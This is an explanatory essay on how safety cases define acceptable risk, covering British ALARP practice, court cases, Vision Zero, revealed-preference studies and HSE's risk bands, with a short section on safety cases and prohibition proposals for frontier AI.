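# Acceptable risk in safety cases: the premises, the value of a prevented fatality, and their use for AI

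## What a safety case claims and what it takes for granted

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given setting. The organisation that builds or runs the system writes the case, and a regulator or other independent reviewer examines it before a decision that is hard to undo, such as opening a plant. British operators of nuclear sites, offshore oil platforms and railways work under such regimes. Since 2024, some AI developers have taken up the idea too.

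Unlike a checklist or an inspection report, a safety case has to be about outcomes. Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, stress that developers have to explain why their evidence shows that the system is safe, rather than only show that they followed a design standard or ran the latest tests. The reviewer assumes the system is unsafe until persuaded by the argument.

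The definition is mostly precise enough to work with, except for the word "acceptably". The most cited wording, from a British defence standard, is "acceptably safe". Buhl and colleagues write "safe enough", and treat it as the same thing as posing no unacceptable risk. *Safety cases* (2026), the guide that Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) gives its inspectors, has no such adverb in its definition, but it expects the case to demonstrate safety to the standard the law requires. That standard includes cutting risk to a level "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), which means, roughly, until any further measure would cost grossly more than it is worth. None of these definitions itself sets how safe is safe enough, and ONR's leaves that judgement to the law.

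### The parts

ONR describes a trail that runs from claims, through arguments, to evidence. A claim is an assertion that the operator can show to be true with suitable confidence, such as that a reactor's fuel will contain its radioactive products during normal operation and foreseeable faults. An argument is the reasoning that connects a claim to its evidence. Evidence consists of facts, such as calculations, test results, operating experience, and data on how well people perform the tasks that safety depends on. Large claims are split into smaller ones until each of the smallest rests on something a reviewer can check.

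The remaining part is context, which some authors call scope. It sets out the conditions under which the argument holds, including the equipment and period it covers and the assumptions about how people will use the equipment. A claim that is true of a plant in its first decade may be false in its second because of corrosion. This is one reason ONR normally expects nuclear operators to review their safety cases at least every ten years.

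### Hazard, risk and residual risk

Safety engineers distinguish between a hazard and a risk, though people often use the words interchangeably in conversation. *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001), published by the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, defines a hazard as a potential for harm that lies in the nature of a thing, and risk as the chance that the hazard will harm someone or something that people value. Comparing risks also requires knowing how bad the harm would be, so risk in the full sense combines the probability of a harm with its severity. A tank of flammable gas is the same hazard in a desert as beside a school, but the risk is much greater at the school, where more people could be hurt.

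HSE gives the example of storing a flammable substance. Strictly, the hazard is the substance's flammability, but HSE prefers to assess the storage because doing so leads directly to the remedies: not storing the substance, storing less of it, switching to a safer one, or using a better tank.

Residual risk is the risk that remains after the operator has adopted all its safety measures. The top claim of a safety case is nearly always about residual risk, because the hazard itself is still present.

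The courts use "risk" in a wider sense. Cullen (1996), in *The Development of Safety Legislation*, recounts a 1993 prosecution of the Science Museum in London over bacteria that might have escaped from its cooling tower and caused legionnaires' disease. The court held that the mere possibility of danger was a "risk" under the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974, and accepted that every urban cooling tower might fall under the same section. An operator therefore cannot escape the duty by showing that the danger was remote. It must show that it took every reasonably practicable precaution, so the main legal question is which precautions were reasonably practicable.

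### From rules to goals

British safety law used to grow in response to individual disasters. In 1862 a pumping beam at Hartley Colliery in Northumberland broke and blocked the only shaft, and 204 miners suffocated. Two years later Parliament required every seam to have at least two shafts or outlets. The rule was clear, easy to check and probably overdue. But by 1972 a century of such rules had produced 30 Acts and 500 sets of regulations, and the Robens Committee, a government inquiry into safety at work, reported that there was too much law.

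Rules of this sort also respond to past accidents. Cullen, a Scottish judge, pointed out that major accidents tend to come from several factors coinciding and are unlikely to repeat themselves exactly. After a chemical plant exploded at Flixborough in 1974 and toxic material escaped at Seveso in Italy two years later, Britain went beyond adding a rule about pipework. From 1984 it required manufacturers who used certain dangerous substances to submit a safety case to HSE, showing that they had identified their major hazards and had them under control.

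*The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) dates the first safety cases to British nuclear regulation in 1965, as a response to the Windscale reactor fire of 1957. The Nuclear Installations Act, under which operators still hold their site licences, also dates from 1965.

The method became famous because of Piper Alpha, a North Sea oil platform that exploded and burned on 6 July 1988, killing 167 men. Government inspectors had visited it regularly. When the energy secretary presented the public inquiry's report to Parliament, he said that Cullen, who chaired the inquiry, had found that senior managers "were too easily satisfied that safety was being maintained" (Hansard 1990). The main one of the report's 106 recommendations was that every operator should prepare a safety case, and that no new installation should start work until the regulator had accepted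 it. The report also recommended that regulations should mostly set goals and leave the means to the operator. The government agreed, and the new regime took effect on 31 May 1993, according to HSE.

The change from rules to goals left open how much safety is enough. A rule that requires two shafts settles that question, whatever the shafts cost. But when one of the 1995 offshore regulations requires operators to take "appropriate measures" to protect people from fire and explosion, somebody has to decide what is appropriate. Cullen said in a 1996 talk that society does not demand the removal of all risk, and asked, "so where is the line to be drawn?" He called that a question of policy for regulators and legislators, and then talked mostly about means.

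There is less evidence that safety cases work than their wide use would suggest. Habli and colleagues, who favour the method, concede that industries adopted it without conclusive proof because it looked sensible, and that without the right attitude it can become mere paperwork. A review made the same criticism about paperwork after the Royal Air Force lost a Nimrod aircraft over Afghanistan in 2006. ONR now warns its inspectors to look out for a "good news culture" in which authors assume the system is safe and explain away their doubts.

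### A gas tank, worked through

Suppose a chemical plant keeps flammable gas in one large tank, and forty people live in the nearest houses. (The plant and the numbers are invented.) The operator's top claim is that the gas store is acceptably safe to operate. The context limits this claim to one tank, filled to no more than a stated maximum, for 25 years of service, with no new houses built any closer.

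The operator divides the claim into three parts. The first is that it has found the significant ways in which gas could escape, and it can support this with the minutes of a study that covered every pipe and valve, along with accident records from similar plants. The second is that its safeguards work, for which it has inspection reports on the tank wall and test results for the gas detectors and the automatic shut-off valve. The third is that the residual risk is acceptably low, for which it needs a calculation.

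Records from similar tanks suggest one large leak every 500 years. The shut-off valve fails to close one time in 50. A leak that nobody stops finds a spark one time in four, and any given resident has an even chance of dying in the fire that follows. Multiplying these gives each resident's yearly risk of death:

1/500 × 1/50 × 1/4 × 1/2 = 1/200,000

A reviewer can challenge every one of those fractions. For example, the crew may have tested the valve only on warm days, in which case they can test it again in cold weather. Such disputes can be hard and expensive to resolve, but more evidence helps.

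Even if everyone agrees that the yearly risk is 1 in 200,000, further tests of the valve can't settle whether that is acceptably low. The operator can point to HSE's guideline figures, under which a yearly risk above 1 in 10,000 is unacceptable for members of the public and one below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable. (The figures date from 2001, but HSE said in 2025 that it had no intention of changing the principles of the framework.) The tank's risk falls between the two, twenty times lower than the limit and five times higher than the level at which regulators usually stop asking for more. But HSE says that such boundaries come out of "much deliberation and negotiation" and reflect what the people involved value. It also says that "tolerable" does not mean "acceptable", only that society will live with the risk for the sake of some benefit while someone keeps it under control. Read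 strictly, "acceptably safe" is therefore a stronger claim than the method can support.

In the middle band, the operator also has to show that no further risk reduction is reasonably practicable. Suppose a second shut-off valve would reduce the failure rate from one in 50 to one in 500, and each resident's risk to 1 in 2 million. Over 25 years, that would prevent an average of 0.0045 deaths among forty residents. The operator can estimate this figure from engineering evidence, but whether preventing 0.0045 deaths is worth the price of a valve is a value judgement that the evidence can't settle.

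### The premises

Concluding from this that a system is "acceptably safe" requires seven premises. The typical safety case does not defend them because they are built into the guidance it follows.

1. People must accept some risk. As long as there is gas in the tank, no arrangement of valves brings the 1 in 200,000 down to zero. Anyone who thinks the residents have a right to zero will want the tank gone, and has no use for the rest of the list.

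2. Weighing benefit against harm can show what level of risk is tolerable. The plant provides jobs and makes something that people buy, and HSE names employment and lower production costs among the benefits for which people generally put up with risk. The premise is that goods like these belong on the same scale as a chance of dying in a fire.

3. Small risks of death can have a price. Nobody proposes to put a figure on the life of a particular resident. The thing for sale is a small cut in risk for each of forty people, when no one can say in advance which of them, if any, it would save.

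4. Comparing cost with that price shows when to stop. If the second valve costs far more than 0.0045 of a prevented death is worth, the operator may leave it out. British practice tilts this comparison towards safety on purpose, but it is still a comparison.

5. Gains and harms add up across people. The 0.0045 pools the risks of forty residents, and the profit on the other side of the ledger may go to shareholders who live nowhere near. HSE grants that a tolerable risk is not one that everybody would agree to have imposed on them.

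6. The sum still works for very large harms. A fire at the tank would kill about twenty of the forty residents at once, roughly once in 100,000 years. In expected deaths that equals twenty separate accidents, with one victim each, over the same period. HSE itself stops short of this premise, since it holds that some consequences are too extreme to risk "however small the likelihood".

7. Analysts know the probabilities well enough. The figure of one leak in 500 years rests on a long record of similar tanks. Take the record away and the multiplication still produces an answer, but the answer is only as good as the guess that went in.

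Someone can accept some of these premises and reject others. A regulator might agree that risk is unavoidable but refuse to put a price on it, and instead require the best available equipment. Doubt about the probabilities undermines more of the argument, because without them we can't calculate the 0.0045 to compare with the cost of the valve.

### Frontier AI

Safety cases reached frontier AI, meaning general-purpose systems at or near the highest level of capability then available, in 2024, when Clymer and colleagues proposed them as a rationale that a system is "unlikely to cause significant harm" in a particular setting. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) quotes this definition but disputes how closely the AI versions follow established practice. Buhl and colleagues then set out the components of a safety case and sketched an example. The UK's AI Security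 Institute made safety cases a research programme, and Anthropic and Google DeepMind brought them into their safety frameworks. In the sketch by Buhl and colleagues, which is purely illustrative, a risk is unacceptable if the chance of an event that kills at least 1,000 people is 1 in 10 million or more per year. That limit looks strict for an event with exactly 1,000 victims, where it works out at 0.0001 expected deaths a year, half the toll of the invented gas tank, but the same limit applies to an event that kills a billion people. There is also no long record of similar systems from which to derive a figure like 1 in 10 million. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) notes that developers discover what these systems can do after training them, whereas aircraft designers work to a specification. The people exposed could be anyone,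 rather than forty residents near a tank, and could include people who have never used the system and whom nobody has asked.

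## Why zero risk is ruled out

Safety engineers give three reasons why people must accept some risk. One is physical, one is economic, and one is that safeguards can themselves cause harm. These are separate arguments, although official guidance tends to combine them, and someone who rejects one may still have to accept another.

### Physics, money and side effects

The physical argument is that an activity stays hazardous for as long as it continues. HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"*, a guide for new staff, lists common fallacies about the "reasonably practicable" test, including the belief that an operator who passes it will have no accidents. HSE replies that risk "can never be entirely eliminated unless the activity is stopped". Each extra valve on the invented gas tank would multiply the risk by a fraction greater than zero, so some risk would remain, and an event such as a power cut could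 disable all the valves at once.

This argument applies only to hazards the activity can't avoid. Some operators, for example, can eliminate the risk of a gas fire by switching to a gas that doesn't burn.

The economic argument is that each further cut in risk costs more than the last, and uses money that could save more lives elsewhere. Suppose every valve on the tank costs £20,000, and a third would cut the risk tenfold, as the second did.

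| Valves | Each resident's yearly risk | Expected deaths over 25 years | Cost per death prevented by the latest valve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 4,000 | 0.25 | – |
| 1 | 1 in 200,000 | 0.005 | about £82,000 |
| 2 | 1 in 2 million | 0.0005 | about £4.4 million |
| 3 | 1 in 20 million | 0.00005 | about £44 million |

The third valve costs as much as the first but prevents less than a five-hundredth as many deaths. Whether the money would save lives elsewhere depends on whose money it is. A health ministry with a fixed budget has to choose between life-saving uses, but a chemical company that skips a valve may keep the £20,000. The company is then choosing between the residents' safety and its shareholders' income.

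The same reasoning can also favour spending. In HSE's two extreme examples, spending £1 million to spare five workers bruised knees is obviously too much, but spending £1 million to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people is obviously justified. A company cannot argue that it is unable to afford a measure, because HSE disregards an operator's size and finances when it judges what is reasonably practicable.

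A safeguard can also be ruled out, whatever its cost, because it creates more risk than it removes. Builders put up scaffold fans, sloping platforms that catch falling objects, to protect people in the street below. But the scaffolders who fit the fans may fall. HSE expects the builder to fit the fans and to make the scaffolders' work as safe as is reasonably practicable. If the danger to the scaffolders still exceeds the danger to the public, the builder should leave the fans off. People who object to putting a price on death still have to take this argument seriously, because it weighs injuries against injuries. However, it rules out only particular safeguards, and it would no longer apply to the fans if there were a safe enough way to fit them.

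### Edwards and the mine roadway

The leading British case concerns the death of Joseph Edwards, a colliery timberman, whose job was to prop up a mine's roof and walls. He was walking along an underground roadway at Marine Colliery when a mass of material fell from the wall and killed him. The wall was hard fireclay without timber supports. It concealed a fossilised tree that formed a "glassy slant", a slippery surface that does not bind to the rock around it.

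The Coal Mines Act 1911 required owners to make the roof and sides of every travelling road secure. An owner who failed to do so could escape liability only by proving that avoiding the failure had not been reasonably practicable. The National Coal Board argued that the wall had seemed strong and had shown no sign of the defect. It said that if it had to support this roadway, it would have to support every roadway in every mine, which would be far too expensive.

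In *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), the Court of Appeal rejected that defence. The Board needed to support only the roadways that required it, and had never compared the cost of doing so with the risk. Lord Justice Asquith said that, before any accident, an owner must weigh the risk against the sacrifice in money, time or trouble needed to avert it, and is excused only if there is "a gross disproportion between them". Lord Justice Tucker added that the greater the risk, the less weight cost should have.

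Asquith also called "reasonably practicable" a narrower term than "physically possible". The Board could physically have put timber along every roadway it owned, but the cost meant that the law did not require it. Much of the risk that operators describe as unavoidable could also be removed if somebody paid to do so. The Board still lost, because it had compared the risk in one place with the cost of a remedy everywhere. HSE now tells inspectors to consider risks location by location, since a measure that costs too much across a whole system may be reasonable at its most dangerous points.

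### Benzene and the meaning of "safe"

American courts reached a similar conclusion in a case where a regulator had asked for too much. The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) presumed that no exposure to a cancer-causing substance was safe unless somebody proved otherwise, so it set limits at the lowest level that industry could reach without ruin. In 1978 it cut the limit for benzene, an industrial chemical that causes leukaemia at high doses, from 10 parts per million of air to 1.

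By OSHA's figures, the new limit would reduce benzene exposure for 35,000 workers. The cost per worker ranged from $1,390 in rubber manufacturing to $82,000 in the refineries that produced benzene. An industry witness calculated that the limit would prevent at most one death from leukaemia and one from another cancer every six years. OSHA rejected his calculation but offered no estimate of its own, maintaining that nobody could draw a reliable curve relating dose to deaths.

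In *Industrial Union Department, AFL-CIO v. American Petroleum Institute* (1980), the US Supreme Court struck down OSHA's tighter limit on workers' exposure to benzene. Justice Stevens, writing for a plurality, said that "safe" does not mean "risk-free". People drive cars and breathe city air, and few would call these activities unsafe. Before OSHA could tighten a limit, it had to find that the existing one left workers facing a significant risk. A one-in-a-billion chance of dying from a drink of chlorinated water could not be significant, but a one-in-a-thousand chance of dying from petrol fumes might well be. Stevens left OSHA to decide where to draw the line between these two risks, which differ by a factor of a million.

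This is a weak rejection of zero, because Stevens was interpreting a statute and the US Supreme Court left open whether OSHA had to weigh costs against benefits. He also pointed out that OSHA had not followed its own logic. If no dose was safe, OSHA should have set each industry's limit as close to zero as that industry could manage. Instead it set a limit of 1 part per million for all of them, though some unions argued that certain industries could go well below that. Nobody suggested giving up benzene, because the economy depended on it.

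Both courts refused to require zero risk, but they put the burden of proof on different parties. In *Edwards* the mine owner had to show that a precaution was not worth taking. In the benzene case the agency had to show that a significant risk was more likely than not before it could demand a precaution. So when a hazard is poorly understood, an operator under the British rule tends to have a duty to act, while a regulator under the American rule may be unable to impose one.

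### Laws and policies that aim at zero

Some legislators have required zero risk anyway. The Delaney Clause in American food law imposes zero tolerance for cancer-causing additives. According to lecture notes from the University of Pittsburgh, this eventually led to a compromise in which people treated an added cancer risk of one in a million or less as no risk. In 1996 Congress exempted pesticide residues from the clause. A zero-risk rule is workable for a food colouring, which the manufacturer can leave out with little loss, but it is much harder to apply to traces of pesticide on crops, because farmers have to protect their crops somehow.

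Sweden's Vision Zero, which parliament adopted in 1997, has a harder task because it allows traffic to continue. The long-term goal is that nobody should be killed or seriously injured on the roads. Road designers must assume that drivers will make mistakes and build roads where those mistakes don't kill. Roundabouts, the standard example, cause more crashes than traffic lights, but at lower speeds, so fewer people die. Claes Tingvall, one of the policy's leading advocates, wrote in 1997 that planners must always take an opportunity to save lives unless a more cost-effective measure would save as many. His version lets planners use cost to choose between measures, but not to justify doing nothing.

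Sweden's road deaths have fallen sharply but are still well above zero. Trafikanalys' *Vägtrafikskador 2025* (2026), the country's official road casualty statistics, recorded 203 deaths in 2025, the lowest number since the Second World War. Deaths per inhabitant had fallen by 71% since 2000. The Brussels Times' *EU road deaths drop slightly in 2025* reported that Sweden also had the lowest rate in the European Union, at 20 deaths per million people. But the Swedish government's interim target is at most 133 deaths in 2030, and *Kort sammanfattning av Analysrapporten 2024*, a summary by the national transport administration, Trafikverket, reported that the 2024 total of 213 was too high to be on course for it. Deaths fell by ten in 2025 and would have to fall by an average of 14 a year from then on to meet the target.

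These figures do not show how much of the decline came from the goal itself rather than from better cars or medical care. Norway also has a zero vision, and its road deaths rose from 87 to 111 in 2025, according to MojaNorwegia's *It hasn't been this bad in years. Tragic accident statistics for 2025* (2026). However, one bad year in a small country is weak evidence.

Critics call it irrational to pursue a goal that nobody can reach, and predict that the people responsible for it will lose heart. The Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson and Karin Edvardsson defended such goals in 2005, arguing that the point of a goal is to be "achievement-inducing", meaning that it guides and motivates people towards the state it describes. A goal can do that without being fully attainable, as long as people can get closer to it and can tell whether they are. Vision Zero also gives road agencies and carmakers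 a common direction over decades. Hansson's *Zero visions and other safety principles* groups Vision Zero with cost-benefit analysis and fixed risk limits as an "aspiration principle", a rule about what level of safety to aim for.

Hansson's defence is compatible with the physical argument because it does not require anyone to believe that deaths will stop next year. It differs from British practice in how it regards the deaths that remain. HSE separates the question of whether a risk is low enough from the pursuit of continual improvement, so an operator who has met the "reasonably practicable" test need not reduce the risk further until technology or knowledge changes. Under Vision Zero, work to prevent the 203 deaths must continue.

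In practice, Sweden trades safety for mobility too. The most common speed limits on the roads where people died in 2025 were 70 and 80 kilometres an hour. A walking-pace limit everywhere would prevent most such deaths, but Sweden has not imposed one.

### The option of not doing it

HSE's statement of the physical argument includes the exception "unless the activity is stopped". The residents near the gas tank can have zero risk from it if the operator empties the tank. The argument therefore establishes only that an activity carries some risk if it goes ahead.

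That condition is easy to overlook. *The UK regulatory approach to the management of risks*, European ALARA Network's account of British practice, describes the risk of harm as "an inescapable aspect of life". This is true of life as a whole, but a particular risk may still be avoidable. The residents will face traffic and illness anyway, but that is no reason to put a gas tank next to them. To justify the tank, the operator has to argue that its benefits are worth the risk, which is a different premise and needs its own defence.

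The "reasonably practicable" test usually applies after somebody has decided to go ahead with an activity. Under HSE's guidelines, if a business could not exist without a certain dangerous design, HSE could not reject the design in order to stop the business, and could only ask how to make the design safer. HSE expects such cases to be rare, because most businesses have several ways to achieve what they want. The guidelines date from 2001, and HSE was reviewing them in 2025. Other parts of the law do allow refusal, since some high-risk activities need HSE's consent and inspectors can issue notices that prohibit dangerous work.

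Giving up an activity to eliminate its risk also means giving up its benefits, which may include saved lives. If a town closes its only ambulance station, it eliminates ambulance crashes, but patients may die waiting for an ambulance from elsewhere.

### A prohibition on superintelligence

Snyder Caron and Gupta (2020) argued in *The Social Contract for AI* that a zero-risk policy for AI is almost impossible "without completely stifling innovation in this technology", so the question is how much risk a society will accept for the benefits. They also noted that governments sometimes agree to restrict a technology severely, as they have with certain weapons.

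In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* called on governments to prohibit the development of superintelligence, which it describes as AI that can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. The prohibition would last until there was "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in". Scientists and public figures signed it, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, Prince Harry and Steve Bannon, according to Bloomberg Law's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). The statement, which has no legal force, had 71,390 signatures by late July 2026, and its two conditions were unchanged.

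The signatories are not asking for zero risk, since "safely and controllably" leaves room for some residual risk. Their proposal resembles the offshore rule that no new platform may start work until the regulator has accepted its safety case. Unlike that rule, the statement leaves open who would decide that scientists agree or that the public has bought in. Zvi reports in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* that Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy, called the statement counterproductive and silly, partly because any workable version "would not feel nice to sign".

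A more fundamental reply is that forgoing AI would also lead to deaths. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen wrote in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023) that any deceleration of AI "will cost lives". This is the scaffolding argument on a much larger scale. Here the safeguard is a ban on AI, and it endangers patients whose treatments would arrive later or never.

The reply is legitimate, but its force depends on which benefits the prohibition would delay. Future of Life Institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition* argues that AI tools could help solve the most pressing problems without superintelligence. If that is right, the prohibition would not put most of the lives in Andreessen's argument at risk. If some cures need superintelligence, people will die waiting for them, even if the prohibition is eventually lifted. Economists have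 tried to model this trade-off, but neither the petition nor the manifesto provides the numbers such a model needs.

The owner of a gas tank can eliminate its risk to the neighbours by closing it. An AI developer acting alone can't eliminate the risk from superintelligence by stopping work, because a competitor may build it anyway. The developer can only remove its own contribution to the risk. Governments could eliminate the risk if they acted together and could enforce their agreement.

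## How a tolerable level of risk is chosen

Once people accept that some risk is unavoidable, someone has to decide how much is acceptable. Fischhoff, in *Acceptable Risk*, called this level perhaps the most widely sought quantity in the management of hazardous technologies, since anyone whose technology fell below it could carry on without worrying further about the risk.

Regulators usually choose a tolerable level of risk in one of three ways. They can study the risks that people already put up with, adopt the level that comparable industries achieve, or require safety measures until the next one costs more than it is worth. The first method is the most ambitious, because it tries to infer the tolerable level from the public's own behaviour.

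### Starr and the accident records

The American engineer Chauncey Starr made the best-known attempt to infer a tolerable level of risk from past behavior. His 1969 paper *Social benefit versus technological risk* argued that society uses trial, error and correction to reach acceptable balances between the benefits of technology and the deaths it causes. If so, an analyst can work out those balances from historical statistics. Economists call this method revealed preferences, because it infers what people want from what they do.

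Starr had to assume that national accident records show consistent patterns in the deaths that technology causes. He also had to assume that the preferences behind those patterns last long enough to predict what people will accept in future.

He measured risk in deaths per hour of exposure, and benefit in dollars per person per year. For something people choose to do, such as hunting, he measured the benefit by what the average participant spent on it. For something they can hardly avoid, such as the electricity supply, he used its contribution to their income. National output rises with energy use, and about 35% of American energy went into making electricity, so he valued electricity at about $1,000 a year for each American, almost a quarter of output per person.

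Starr drew three rough conclusions from his graphs:

- The risk that people accept rises with about the cube of the benefit. Miners' accident rates followed this pattern when he plotted them against wages, and he saw it again across other activities. Under a cube law, people accept eight times the risk for twice the benefit.
- People accept voluntary risks about 1,000 times as great as involuntary ones.
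- The death rate from disease works as a psychological yardstick for other risks. Car travel, for example, became nearly universal as its risk fell to slightly below that of disease.

A regulator who trusted these results could estimate the benefit of a new reactor, find the matching point on the involuntary curve, and read off the risk limit. Otway and Cohen (1975), in *Revealed Preferences*, worried that people were already treating the curves almost as laws of behaviour, often without Starr's caveats. They fitted his data again.

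| Data | Starr: accepted risk rises with | Otway and Cohen: accepted risk rises with |
|---|---|---|
| Miners' wages | the cube of the wage | roughly the extra pay itself, after subtracting basic pay |
| Voluntary activities | the cube of the benefit | the benefit to the power 1.8 |
| Involuntary activities | the cube of the benefit | about the sixth power of the benefit |

The miners' result changed because most of a miner's wage pays for digging coal. Otway and Cohen put that part at about $2.00 an hour in 1967 and found that the rest, which might pay for the danger, rose almost linearly with the risk. Smaller mines also tended to pay less and have more accidents, the opposite of what one would expect if wages mainly compensated for danger. Connolly and Mazur, whose 1971 work Otway and Cohen cite, added other kinds of mining and several states, and concluded that the data did not justify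 any general relationship.

The involuntary curve rested on only four points. One, natural hazards, had no benefit, so Starr placed it arbitrarily along the benefit axis. The position of another, electricity, depended heavily on how he valued its benefit. Otway and Cohen divided the entire output of the American electricity, gas and sanitary services industry by the population and got a benefit of about $100 a head, a tenth of Starr's figure. They did not claim that their figure was the right one. But if accepted risk rises with the cube of benefit, a tenfold change in benefit changes the accepted risk by a factor of 1,000, as large as the gap Starr reported between voluntary and involuntary risks.

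People probably do accept more risk when they have some control over it or can avoid it, and Otway and Cohen thought so too. But the figure of 1,000 is unsound, because their two refitted curves cross, so the ratio between them depends on where someone measures it.

### Asking people instead

Fischhoff, Slovic and colleagues (1978) tried a more direct method in *How safe is safe enough*. They asked 76 members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic organisation, to rate the risk and benefit of 30 activities and technologies and to say what level of risk would be acceptable for each.

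Participants' ratings of current risk and benefit showed little systematic relationship, whereas they should have seen riskier items as more beneficial if society had already struck the right balances. They generally thought that current risks were too high, but the risk levels they would have accepted were higher for more beneficial items. They therefore agreed with Starr that more risk is acceptable from a more useful technology, but disagreed that existing technologies had ended up at the right level.

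The participants also rated nine qualities of each hazard, including whether people ran the risk voluntarily, how well they understood it and how much they dreaded it. These ratings reduced to two underlying dimensions, which helped to predict how much risk participants would accept for a given benefit. Two hazards with the same death rate can therefore have different acceptable levels of risk. In Britain, HSE's *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* (1992) mentions a suggestion that people tolerate the idea of sudden death from electricity at home, then about 40 deaths a year, more readily than the thought of an insidious hazard such as poisoning.

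Seventy-six civic activists are a poor sample of a country's population, and respondents give up nothing by telling a researcher that a risk is too high. Someone who wants cars to be ten times safer may refuse to pay for the safer car. The answers can show that people are dissatisfied with a risk, but not what they would give up to reduce it.

Still, the study exposes a gap in Starr's argument. A woman who drives to work along a dangerous road because there is no bus counts in his graphs as having accepted the risk, even if she thinks the road is a disgrace. Other people may run a risk because they don't know how large it is, or because an authority has told them it is fine. Starr acknowledged that "authorities or dogma" can distort how the public accepts involuntary risks.

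Changes over time are just as hard to interpret. Otway and Cohen pointed out that car use in the United States grew about sevenfold while disposable income, adjusted for inflation, grew about fourfold. People may have started driving because they could afford a car, whatever they thought of the danger. Cole and Withey (1981) reviewed the psychology and politics of risk in *Perspectives on Risk Perceptions* and doubted that anyone could identify a socially acceptable threshold.

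### Britain's three bands

British regulators needed a threshold anyway. In 1986 Sir Frank Layfield, who had led the public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station, recommended that HSE publish guidelines on tolerable risk so that the public and Parliament could discuss them. Some experts thought this unwise because they believed most people only wanted to hear that there was no risk. HSE published a first version in 1988 and revised it in 1992, after public comments and a second inquiry, led by Michael Barnes, into a proposed nuclear station at Hinkley Point.

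The scheme sorts risks into three bands, and the gas tank's falls in the middle one. An operator must stop an activity in the top band or make it safer, except in unusual circumstances. The bottom band holds the broadly acceptable risks, which people are prepared to take more or less as they are. These are the lines that HSE drew in 1992:

| Line | Yearly risk of death | Main reason given |
|---|---|---|
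| Limit for workers | 1 in 1,000 | About the most that any large group of British workers ordinarily accepted |
| Limit for the public | 1 in 10,000 | Ten times lower than the limit for workers |
| Benchmark for the public near a new nuclear station | 1 in 100,000 | Barnes's proposal, which a new station could achieve |
| Top of the broadly acceptable band | 1 in 1 million | A very small addition to the ordinary risks of life |

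The limit for workers comes from observed behaviour. HSE compared radiation workers with people in the riskier jobs of risky industries, such as roofers, coalface miners and offshore oil workers. It found that only fishermen and some small groups, including divers and helicopter pilots, faced a risk of more than about 1 in 1,000. This reasoning has the same weakness as Starr's, since someone may work on roofs because they can't find another job.

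The limit also dates quickly. By 1999–2000 the average yearly risk was 1 in 14,564 in mining and quarrying and 1 in 21,438 in construction, according to HSE. Some jobs were much more dangerous than average, but these averages were so far below the limit that it constrained few employers. HSE conceded in 2001 that the individual limits "rarely bite", explaining that they came from the activities that were hardest to control, but it kept them.

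HSE wrote that it "seems clear" that the limit for the public should be at least ten times lower than for workers. That factor is much smaller than Starr's 1,000 between voluntary and involuntary risks, although workers' risks are not entirely voluntary. The resulting limit happened to equal the average risk of dying in a traffic accident. This comparison makes the limit easier to imagine, but a plant exactly at the limit would add an equal risk to the one its neighbours already ran from traffic, without the benefit of travel.

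Barnes wanted a stricter limit of 1 in 100,000 for the public. HSE took him to be judging one proposed station rather than all industry, so it kept 1 in 10,000 as the general limit and adopted his figure as a benchmark for new nuclear stations. It justified the benchmark by saying that a new station could broadly achieve this level and that inspectors could measure it. The benchmark is therefore based on what engineers can build, unlike the general limit, which is based on the risks people have tolerated. HSE rejected Barnes's suggested limit of 1 in 5,000 on the average risk to a plant's workers, because an operator could lower the average by counting more people who never go near the radiation.

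HSE justified the line at one in a million a year by comparing this risk to the chance of being electrocuted at home, which it observed does not lead people to change their behaviour. In 2001 HSE added that the background risk of death, averaged over a lifetime, is about 1 in 100 a year, so a risk of one in a million a year increases it by a ten-thousandth. It also argued that many activities with risks of this size save lives overall. For example, electricity kills a few people every year, but it heats homes and runs life-support machines.

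The argument about electricity concerns benefits and is separate from the argument that the risk is small. Smallness alone is a weak reason to impose a risk on someone, because small risks accumulate. Both lines apply to one source at a time, and a hundred sources at one in a million each add up to 1 in 10,000, the limit for the public. HSE has become slightly stricter about risks below the lower line. In 1992 it said that it would not be reasonable to consider improvements that cost money for such risks, but by 2001 it said that operators must still take any reasonably practicable measure.

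### Why cost-benefit analysis needs a limit

HSE describes the scheme as combining three principles. The top band rests on equity, the idea that everyone has an unconditional right to a certain level of protection. The lower two bands rest mainly on comparing costs and benefits. Good engineering practice applies in all three bands, so an operator normally has to match the standard precautions of its industry before anyone calculates a risk.

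Each principle causes problems if a regulator relies on it alone. Equity tends to produce limits based on worst cases that rarely happen. A rule requiring the best available technology everywhere would, in HSE's example, make furniture factories stay as clean as factories that produce medicines. Cost-benefit analysis sets no upper limit on risk.

The invented gas tank shows how that could happen. Its second valve prevented deaths at a cost of about £4.4 million each, and its third at about £44 million. An owner who values a prevented death at £2 million, and only compares costs with benefits, will fit one valve and leave the residents with a yearly risk of 1 in 200,000. At £10 million, the owner will fit two and leave them with 1 in 2 million. The value of a prevented death and the price of a valve determine the risk, so nobody has to choose a tolerable level. But if valves cost a thousand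 times as much, even the first would fail the comparison, and the residents would face a risk of 1 in 4,000, which is above the British limit for the public. A fixed limit rules out such a risk regardless of the price of valves.

### Numbers that depend on the setting

HSE calls its figures for the three bands guidelines and sometimes overrides them. In the late 1990s, the average yearly risk to a member of the public of dying from gas used in buildings was about 1 in 1.5 million, which is below the broadly acceptable line. HSE still took enforcement action, partly because unscrupulous landlords were endangering their tenants by skipping cheap safety checks. The deaths were easy to prevent, and the tenants were often young and had little control over the boiler.

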